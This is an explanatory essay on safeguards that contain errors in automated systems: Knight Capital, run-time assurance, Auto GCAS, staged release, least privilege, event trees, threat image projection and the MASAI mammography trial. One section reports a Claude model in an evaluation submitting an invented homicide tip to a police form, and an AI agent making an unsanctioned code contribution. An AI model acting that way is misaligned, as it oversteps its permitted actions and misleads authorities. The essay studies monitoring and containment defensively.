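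When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders for trades that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute of trading.

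Knight had many chances to detect the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. But their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

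Engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on controlling the risks of market access. Any firm could miss a server, but Knight had very little in place to limit the resulting losses, which grew at $10 million a minute.

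### Interlocks and hard limits

Interlocks and hard limits limit harm without relying on anyone to notice an error. An interlock, such as the hardware ones AECL left out of the Therac-25, physically or logically prevents an unsafe state. A hard limit caps how much a system can do, or how fast. *Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a set of slides for a Carnegie Mellon course, gives the example of a smart toaster with a maximum toasting time and a separate heat sensor. These keep the toaster from burning down the kitchen even if its model badly misjudges the bread.

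Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Preventing the router from trading more shares than the customer ordered would have been even simpler, because it requires no judgement about what counts as a suspiciously large position. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

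A limit fails if it applies to the wrong quantity. Knight limited its order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. This couldn't stop millions of unwanted orders at normal prices, and it didn't cover the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Similarly, the hospital's single-dose limit can't stop the model from ordering a weekly drug daily. Limits on individual parts also may not limit the total. Some of Knight's trading groups had their own limits, but the firm had no overall limit that would automatically block further orders.

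Choosing the limit is also difficult. It has to allow for the busiest legitimate day, so an error on a quiet day can do a lot of damage before reaching it. If designers set it lower, staff will keep asking for exceptions, and someone may eventually switch it off. One compromise is to alert a person at a low threshold and stop the system at a higher one.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

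Fixed limits don't work well when safety depends on the situation. A train can safely run at full speed on clear track, but not with an obstacle 300 metres ahead. The *Simplex* design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this with two controllers and a monitor. A complex controller, which might be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. The monitor hands control to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe. Aviation engineers call this general approach *run-time assurance*, and Kaestner and Vasilescu call it "doer-checker".

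The monitor's job is easier than the complex controller's, because it doesn't have to find the best action. It only has to know whether a safe recovery is still possible. Suppose a train is moving at 30 metres a second, and its brakes can reduce that by 1 metre a second every second. It needs

30² / (2 × 1) = 450 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks once a second and the brakes take two seconds to engage, the train may travel another 90 metres first. The monitor therefore has to take over when an obstacle is 540 metres away, whatever the complex controller is planning.

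This calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. On wet rails, the brakes might slow the train by only 0.7 metres per second each second, and it would need about 730 metres in total to stop. A monitor that assumed dry rails would take over at 540 metres, and the train would hit the obstacle at almost 60 kilometres an hour.

Kaestner and Vasilescu describe a similar case, in which a car's neural network ignores a slippery patch of road. When the car starts to leave its lane, the safety controller steers it back. This works only if the tyres still have enough grip by then. The controller also can't help if it relies on the sensor that misled the network.

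Run-time assurance suits trains and aircraft because engineers can calculate whether the vehicle can still recover. Nobody has an equivalent formula for an agent that writes emails, but designers can use the idea for parts of its work, for example by blocking any deletion unless a separate program confirms that a recent backup exists.

### A machine that contains a pilot's error

The complex controller can also be a person. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. Healthy, well-trained pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target, or have passed out in a hard turn. Earlier systems only warned pilots, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning and a disoriented one may not believe it.

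Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency recovery now, rolling upright and pulling up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. When the path is about to touch the terrain, the system takes control, carries out the recovery, and then gives control back to the pilot.

The system looks at the recovery path, so a pilot can fly straight at a mountain without triggering it as long as there is still time to pull up. Fighter pilots have good reasons to fly low and dive steeply, and would soon turn off a system that kept interrupting them. The system's designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. By the time the system acts, a pilot who was aware of the danger would almost certainly have pulled up already. The pilot can also override it.

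In 2016, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a hard turn. The F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet and reached more than 600 knots while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive after it had fallen below 9,000 feet, and the student survived. An aircraft in a 50-degree dive at 650 knots loses about 840 feet every second, so waiting for the student to respond could easily have been fatal. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

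Uber's engineers dealt with the same trade-off in the Tempe car by using a fixed one-second delay, regardless of how much time was left. Auto GCAS also waits, but it calculates how long it can safely wait. That calculation is easier for a mountain, which is mapped and stationary, than for a pedestrian.

The system can still fail if the map omits a new tower, the aircraft's estimate of its position is wrong, or the aircraft is flying too slowly to climb. It also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

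### Safe states, and systems that can't safely stop

Many systems have a *fail-safe state* that they can enter whenever something seems wrong. For a radiotherapy machine, this is having the beam off, and for a train it is usually standing still. Traditional train brakes need air pressure to keep them released, so if a pipe breaks, the train stops without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

However, a state that is normally safe can be dangerous in some situations. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, its passengers are often better off if it continues to the next station. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a hospital can't switch off a ventilator because its software is malfunctioning. Even Knight had no perfectly safe way to stop. Its router handled at least 1% of US share trading, so switching it off would have left customers' orders waiting. That would have kept the problem from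 growing, but it wouldn't have reversed the billions of dollars of trades Knight had already made by mistake.

A system that can't stop needs a reduced mode to fall back on, which Kaestner and Vasilescu call graceful degradation. A self-driving car might slow down and keep farther from other traffic. The hospital could stop using the model's drafts for high-risk drugs, then for all drugs if the problem continued, and have physicians write those orders themselves.

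This works only if the fallback is ready. The hospital needs enough physicians on duty to write every order, and they need to remember how. The hospital should use the manual process regularly, because faults can build up unnoticed in anything that people rarely use. Knight's Power Peg, for example, had been broken for seven years when the eighth server ran it.

### Delays and reversible actions

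A delay between a decision and its effect gives people time to cancel it. In the refund example, suppose each payment waits an hour before leaving the shop's account. Staff notice the error and stop the agent after 35 minutes, so they can cancel all 3,500 payments. If the payments wait only 20 minutes, those from the first 15 minutes have already gone, and the shop can cancel only 2,000.

But a delay helps only if the error is visible while the action is still waiting. If the shop learns about wrong refunds only when they appear in customers' accounts, an hour's delay just means it finds out an hour later. At the hospital, holding the order for the weekly drug overnight helps if a pharmacist looks at it in the meantime, but not if a blood test is the first sign of the error. Delays can also do harm, since a patient with a serious infection needs the antibiotic right away.

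The alternative is to let the action take effect but make it easy to reverse. Kaestner and Vasilescu suggest automating only actions that people can undo, or redesigning actions to make them reversible. Their examples include a thermostat that people can override, one-click shopping with free returns, and an appeal process for users a website has wrongly banned as spammers.

Some of these errors are harder to reverse than others. Overriding the thermostat takes a second, but a user who wins an appeal after a month has still lost the month. A warehouse can easily take back one wrong parcel but may not be able to handle 3,500 returns. Someone who has read a confidential email can't be made to forget it. Other people may also have acted on an error before it is reversed. Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Some other investors got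 worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Even if Knight had sold every unwanted share at the price it paid, those investors' trades would have stood.

People should be able to undo an action for longer than it usually takes to discover an error. A folder that keeps deleted files for 30 days doesn't help if someone discovers a mistaken deletion after ten weeks.

### Staged release

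Organisations often give a new version to a small share of users first, so that any new error affects fewer people. Suppose the hospital's model drafts 100,000 orders a year, and a new version makes a new kind of serious error in 1 of every 20 orders. If the hospital uses the new version for 1% of orders, it has a 95% chance of encountering the error within about three weeks. If staff then take a week to work out what is wrong, they can expect about one more error. If the new version drafted every order, they could expect nearly 100 in that week.

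A small trial is much less useful for rare errors. If the new error occurs in 1 order out of 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A trial on 1% of orders would take three years to reach that number. Long before then, the hospital will probably have decided the new version is fine. These calculations also hold only if someone recognises the error as soon as it happens, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that.

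Knight installed its new code in stages over several days. But the trading programme the code was written for didn't begin until August 1, so the earlier stages apparently gave Knight no experience of how the code handled the programme's orders. A better staged release would have sent a few real orders through each server and compared what came out with what went in. Staging also created the risk that servers would run different versions of the code, which is what happened.

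Designers usually count on returning to the old version if a new one fails. Knight's engineers in effect did this when they removed the new code, but the old version was the dangerous one. It had been harmless only while nobody used the setting that activated Power Peg, and customers' new orders were now using that setting. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works with everything that has changed around it, so rollbacks need testing too.

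### Isolation and limited permissions

Isolation keeps a fault in one part of a system from reaching the others. In 1997, invalid data in a database on the USS Yorktown, a US Navy cruiser, led to a division by zero that crashed the ship's whole network. Kaestner and Vasilescu say the ship could not move for three hours. They recommend separating safety-critical parts from the rest, such as by keeping a plane's entertainment system unconnected to its flight controls. Where the parts must communicate, designers can put a check at the connection.

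The related principle of *least privilege* means giving each component only the access it needs. Kaestner and Vasilescu show how much this can matter by comparing two designs for a language model that reads email. In the first, the model rates how positive each message is, and ordinary software accepts only "positive", "neutral" or "negative" and counts any other answer as neutral. In the second, the model is an agent that can fetch and send emails on its own. If the model misinterprets a message, the first design miscounts it in a report, while the second might send a private email to the wrong person.

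The first design is also less useful, as Kaestner and Vasilescu hint in their heading for it. People want agents because agents can do many different things, but every permission that makes an agent more useful can also make its errors more harmful. A sensible compromise is to separate reading from acting. The hospital's model could read the whole chart but write only to a list of drafts, and nothing on that list would reach the pharmacy without a physician's approval.

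Isolation doesn't make the permitted output correct, so a manager may still make a bad decision because of a miscounted report. Permissions also tend to grow over time, because people notice immediately when an agent lacks access it needs but rarely notice when it has access it doesn't need.

### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

Knight's router made millions of wrong trades in under an hour. At the AI company Anthropic, a single wrong action went undiscovered for more than two months. The company disclosed it, along with other actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

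On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police form for tips. The model used the form to submit an invented claim that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

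According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Lists of forbidden actions generally have this weakness because someone has to think of each action beforehand. A safer rule would have let the model read any page but send information only to sites that had agreed to take part.

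Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, so a stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened it by about ten days at most. If the model had sent one false tip a day, it would have sent more than 70 before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

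The false tip that Claude submitted to a police website did little harm because a filter outside Anthropic's control stopped it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that filter, and a more convincing tip might have got through and taken up investigators' time.

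Outside safeguards of this kind can also depend on people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test that summer in which an AI agent made an unsanctioned contribution to a real software project and a human reviewer rejected it.

After finding these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is a crude but strong form of containment, because it works even against actions that nobody has foreseen or noticed. However, it makes some tests less realistic and may make others impossible to run.

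Deciding when to restore access is harder. Anthropic tested its tools on the cases it had described, and they blocked all of them. This test is necessary but easy, because the company already knew what to look for. It would learn more by having people who had not seen the tools plant new kinds of unwanted action in a simulated internet, then measuring how many the monitoring caught and how quickly.

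### Who may stop the system

A person who notices an error may still hesitate to stop the system. Knight's staff saw the position growing but had no procedure for such an incident, and relied mainly on engineers trying to find the cause. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Waiting to understand a problem before doing anything drastic is natural, but it can be very expensive. Suppose stopping Knight's router for five minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business. Letting it malfunction for that long cost about $50 million. On these figures, stopping the router was the better choice if the chance of a malfunction was more than 2%. Staff who wait until they are sure are in effect requiring that chance to be close to 100%.

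Designers can make the decision to stop a system easier by choosing the conditions in advance, such as "if this account passes its limit and nobody can explain why within one minute, disconnect the router". The person on duty should be able to act on that rule without finding a manager, and managers shouldn't punish them for a false alarm. A rule that causes frequent needless stops will lose people's support, so someone should review each stop and adjust the conditions.

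The stop also has to work when the rest of the system is failing. If the command passes through the malfunctioning software, the software may not carry it out, or may do so too slowly. Stopping an AI agent may not cancel payments it has already scheduled or halt other agents it has given work to. Practising the stop on the real system is the surest way to find such gaps.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. In the hospital, any nurse or pharmacist might be allowed to suspend the model's drafts, but only a specialist who had looked into the problem could turn them back on. Restarting was far too easy on the Therac-25, because operators could do it after a pause by pressing a single key.

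## How is the reliability of the whole system established?

Suppose the hospital has its physicians, pharmacists, dose limits and rules for stopping the model. Whether these safeguards are good enough depends on how many wrong orders still reach patients. The hospital can estimate that number by measuring how well each check works and combining the results, or it can count the harm directly. Both methods need more data than most people expect.

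### Two models in the same hospital

An event tree can combine the measurements by following errors through each check in turn. The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital is choosing between two models that would each draft 100,000 orders a year. Model A gets 2,000 wrong and model B gets 1,000 wrong. Physicians catch 90% of A's errors but only 70% of B's, because B's errors look more plausible and physicians are less alert to rarer errors.

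A pharmacist then checks the approved orders. The pharmacist would miss 10% of the errors if they worked independently of the physicians, but the nuclear industry's equations put this at 55% for high dependence. Dose limits in the dispensing software then stop half of the remaining errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts out of 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong after the physicians | 200 | 300 |
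| Wrong after an independent pharmacist | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong after a highly dependent pharmacist | 110 | 165 |
| Wrong after the dose limits (dependent pharmacist) | 55 | about 83 |

Model B makes half as many errors as model A, but the system is less reliable with B because about 50% more errors leave the pharmacy than with A. This difference is easy to overlook if the hospital reports the percentage of orders that end up right, which is 99.95% with A and 99.92% with B.

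The gap could be much wider. If B's errors look plausible to physicians, they may look plausible to pharmacists too, so dependence may be higher for B than for A. If the pharmacist's check were independent for A and highly dependent for B, the last row would be 10 and 83.

If the later checks catch both models' errors at the same rate, the choice depends only on how many of each model's errors the physicians catch. B is safer if they catch more than 80% of its errors, because fewer than 200 then get past them.

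### Severity, false alarms and workload

So far the tree does not account for severity. Suppose 20% of A's remaining errors could seriously injure someone, compared with 10% of B's. A then lets through 11 dangerous orders a year and B about 8, so B is safer after all. The hospital should probably draw a separate tree for each kind of serious error, since its checks also catch different kinds at different rates.

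False alarms have to be counted separately. Suppose physicians wrongly reject 1% of B's 99,000 correct drafts, or 990 a year. The hospital then tells them to be stricter, and they catch 80% of B's errors but wrongly reject 3% of its correct drafts. The number of wrong orders leaving the pharmacy falls from about 83 to 55, while false alarms rise to 2,970. That is 72 extra false alarms for each additional wrong order stopped. The stricter review is worthwhile if a false alarm takes five minutes, but not if it often delays an urgent antibiotic.

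The 1,980 extra false alarms also take 330 hours, at ten minutes each. If that time comes from the pharmacists, and they start to miss 65% of the errors reaching them instead of 55%, then 65 wrong orders get through instead of 55, which removes more than a third of the benefit. A simple event tree leaves this out because it treats every catch rate as fixed.

There is some evidence that workload has this effect. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners who searched X-ray images of bags. When the workload was high, their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, slightly at first and then faster as the shift went on.

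### Which number matters most

The hospital multiplies the inputs together, so halving the model's error rate or any one check's miss rate halves the number of wrong orders. The inputs differ in how well the hospital knows them. This table changes one input at a time for model B, over a range that the hospital might consider plausible:

| Input | Plausible range | Wrong orders leaving the pharmacy |
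|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 0.8% to 1.2% | 66 to 99 |
| Share of errors the dose limits stop | 30% to 70% | 50 to 116 |
| Physicians' catch rate | 50% to 90% | 28 to 138 |
| Pharmacist's miss rate on errors the physicians missed | 10% to 100% | 15 to 150 |

The model's error rate, the number a vendor is most likely to advertise, matters least here because specialists can estimate it closely by checking a random sample of drafts. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

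The pharmacist's miss rate matters most because the hospital knows how often pharmacists miss errors in general, but not how often they miss errors that physicians have already missed. The hospital should measure this next. A hospital with well-studied staff and an untested model might need to measure the model first, so each hospital has to make this table for itself.

### How many errors it takes to measure a check

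A check that misses a share p of errors has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching n errors in a row. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same formula for software that fails on a share p of its inputs.

Suppose a physician has caught all n errors so far. The true miss rate may not be zero, since the physician may have been lucky. The usual upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

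(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The hospital therefore needs about 300 errors, all caught by the physician, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss raises the requirement to about 475 errors, and two raise it to about 630. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly finds that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim.

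If the model gets 1% of its drafts wrong, it takes about 30,000 reviewed drafts to collect 300 errors. Specialists, rather than the physician, also have to identify which drafts were wrong, which would take them 1,500 hours at three minutes a draft.

Choosing between two systems can take far less data than proving that a check is excellent. If physicians miss 30 of 100 errors by model B, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from 21% to 40%. That range is wide, but all of it is above 20%, the miss rate beyond which B is the worse choice. A hundred errors would therefore be just about enough to choose A over B, provided that the 10% miss rate for model A is right.

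The 3/n rule also assumes that the errors are unrelated trials. Suppose that 250 of the 300 errors are the same weekly drug ordered daily, and the physician knows that drug well. Those 250 catches may count as little more than one trial, which leaves about 51 useful trials and an upper bound of 6% instead of 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao find situations in which a flawless record gives less confidence in a system than a record with some failures, because a long flawless record can also be a sign that the tests were much the same.

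### Planted errors: what airports have learned

An organisation can plant errors instead of waiting for 300 real ones. Airports do this with *threat image projection*. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the pictures of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss.

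The planted images also give screeners practice, since real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise never see one. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They examined how many images are needed to tell good screeners from weaker ones, using *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

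Over the four years, the scores became less informative because the average hit rate rose to about 90%, leaving most screeners near the top of the scale with similar scores. In the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images per screener, and more than half of the screeners had not seen that many. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the hit rate rose because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use for a long time.

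Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which testers tried to take prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in these tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But they caught only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The researchers warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones.

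Planted errors are useful for comparing people, or the same people over time, but less useful for estimating the probabilities in an event tree. If the airport assumed a catch rate of 90% but caught only 79% of threats, it would expect 10 misses in every 100 threats and get 21. The 79% isn't the true rate for real threats either, because the airport's own staff chose what the testers carried and where they hid it.

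Some planted threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. A bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. The screeners found such problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

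Screeners' scores would mean little if they were finding the flaws instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by having 83 other screeners search for the same threats. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Most of the difference between planted images and covert tests therefore probably has another cause, possibly that the system places threats at random, while a tester can hide them.

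The records also lack a false alarm rate. Screeners stop many bags for legitimate reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the airport's system did not separate these stops from mistaken ones.

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by planting errors that audits have already found in its model's work, instead of having pharmacists invent them, and by retiring each one after a few uses. It can also mix in correct orders to measure false alarms. If 3% of drafts were planted, a physician who reviewed 100 drafts a day would see 100 planted ones in about seven weeks. However, people find errors more easily when errors are more common, so the measured catch rate would apply only while the hospital kept planting them.

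### Near misses and audits

Near-miss reports describe real errors, including kinds that nobody would have thought to plant. As in the radiotherapy studies, though, they are a poor basis for catch rates because they omit errors that nobody noticed or reported. Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If reports double after the hospital introduces a new model, the model may be worse, the staff may be more alert, or the reporting form may be shorter.

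Audits of accepted cases can find errors that every check missed, but such errors are rare in a good system. With model B, about 83 of 100,000 orders are still wrong when they leave the pharmacy. An audit of 1,000 orders would find less than one error on average, and would find none 44% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that B is worse than A, the hospital would have to audit about 140,000 orders from each model. If it audited orders just after the physicians approved them, when more errors remain, it would need about 39,000 from each. The main reason to measure the checks separately and combine the results in a tree is that each check can then be measured where errors are still common enough to count.

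Auditors also miss errors. To estimate how many, two auditors can check the same orders separately. Suppose the first finds eight errors and the second finds six, four of which the first also found. The second auditor found half of the first one's errors, so presumably those six are about half of all the errors, and the total is about 12. Together they found 10, so they probably missed about two. If both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, the true total is higher.

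Breast screening has a natural audit, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later. An *interval cancer* is one that appears after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Often it is not the result of a radiologist's error, though it may look like one. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the original images for 46 interval cancers. They classed 17% as missed and found no sign of cancer in 41%. The rest showed only faint signs. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme were potentially missed. Even these figures may overstate the original readers' errors, since someone who knows that a woman later developed cancer may see signs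 that were not obvious at the time.

### MASAI: testing a whole system by its outcomes

Researchers can test whole systems, rather than each check, by randomly assigning people to one of two systems and comparing the outcomes. The MASAI trial, the Swedish mammography study mentioned earlier, assigned about 53,000 women to each group between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

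In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other group, an AI system first gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the images before turning on the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists were supposed to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

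The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in the readers' skill can't easily explain the results. The software failed on 342 examinations. Those women got the standard two readings, but the trial still counted them in the AI group. This is the right choice for testing a system, because a hospital that buys the software will also have to cope with its failures.

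| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the group without AI, with almost the same number of false alarms. But the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which took two more years to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly fewer interval cancers with AI than without.

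The trial found that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but it did not establish that AI lowered the rate of cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did by a small margin. This is a good result for a system that needs little more than half the readings, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates it by saying that AI cut the rate by 12%.

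Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers that appeared by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. These percentages are of different totals, 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Most of the extra 65 were probably either cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding the second kind raises the detection rate but leads to needless treatment.

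The evidence on which kind they were is mixed. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, the usual concern. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next round of screening should help, because if the AI group's cancers were found earlier, fewer should turn up then. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

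### What MASAI does not show about each check

The AI set how many radiologists read each mammogram, showed them its risk score and marked suspicious areas. A trial that compares all three functions together with standard reading can't show which of them helped. It also doesn't give the rate at which radiologists caught cancers that the AI scored as low risk, which an event tree would need.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the AI had flagged as extra-high risk. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the radiologists' final decision is important for avoiding false alarms. They are probably right about most of the women who weren't recalled, since recalling them too would have added about 400 recalls to the AI group's 1,110. But the recall rate doesn't show how many of those women had cancer.

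The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, is working on some of these gaps. She told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms to compare how radiologists with and without AI support perform on images with similar risk scores. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in the original images.

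Until then, the result applies only to MASAI's arrangement, in which AI decides how much human reading each case gets. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review that pools many studies, found that similar arrangements kept cancer detection steady and reduced recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one of the two readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. Recalls rose most in programmes that acted on a positive reading from either the person or the AI.

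The system may also have changed during the trial. The AI group had about 20% more cancers found at screening among the first 80,000 women and 29% more overall, so the increase among the remaining 26,000 must have been nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and trust it more, though chance could also explain a difference of this size. If the radiologists did adapt, a hospital new to the software shouldn't expect the trial's average result in its first few months, and nobody knows how the radiologists would do after five years.

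### What testing can't establish

MASAI needed 106,000 women to measure an outcome that affects nearly two in every thousand. Much rarer failures are impractical to measure this way. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its system causes at most one fatal error per million orders. By the 3/n rule, it needs three million orders without a fatal error, which would take 30 years at 100,000 orders a year.

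Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test the software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors, where designers may want a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a single failure to 114 years.

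One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as engineers find it and extrapolate from how fast the failure rate is falling. In one experiment, removing the first six bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

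The other shortcut is to use N-version programming and multiply the programs' failure rates. But showing that the programs fail independently at such low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to multiplying very low miss rates in the hospital's event tree.

Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the one-in-a-billion target would take just over a year. The hospital could test its dose limits this way, by feeding the software millions of artificial orders overnight, but physicians can't review orders any faster in a test than they do at work.

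Artificial orders also have to resemble the real orders the system will receive. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why this is a particular problem for AI. Engineers can't precisely specify what a large neural network should do and then prove that it does so, so testing is the main evidence. They have to test how well a system recognises unfamiliar situations using situations they already know about, and they can't check before the system is in use whether these represent what it will meet.

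Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A hospital can realistically show that its physicians miss fewer than 5% of a common kind of error, which requires them to catch about 60 such errors in a row. A claim that the whole system fails only once in ten million orders must rest mostly on assumptions.

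### When the model or the staff change

Even good evidence describes only the system that the hospital tested. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had not found. The AI had improved only at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding.

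The new version may still improve the whole system, for example by sending more cancers to a second reader. But MASAI can't show by how much, because changing the scores also changes which mammograms get two readers and what those readers expect to see. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using AI support. Their radiologists may also differ from the trial's 16, nearly all of whom had more than five years' experience.

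A vendor can easily update a model faster than a hospital can measure it. Model B makes 1,000 errors a year, so collecting 300 of them takes about 16 weeks, even if specialists find every one. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the hospital will never finish measuring one version before the next arrives. New staff and longer shifts also change the physicians' catch rate before the hospital can finish measuring it.

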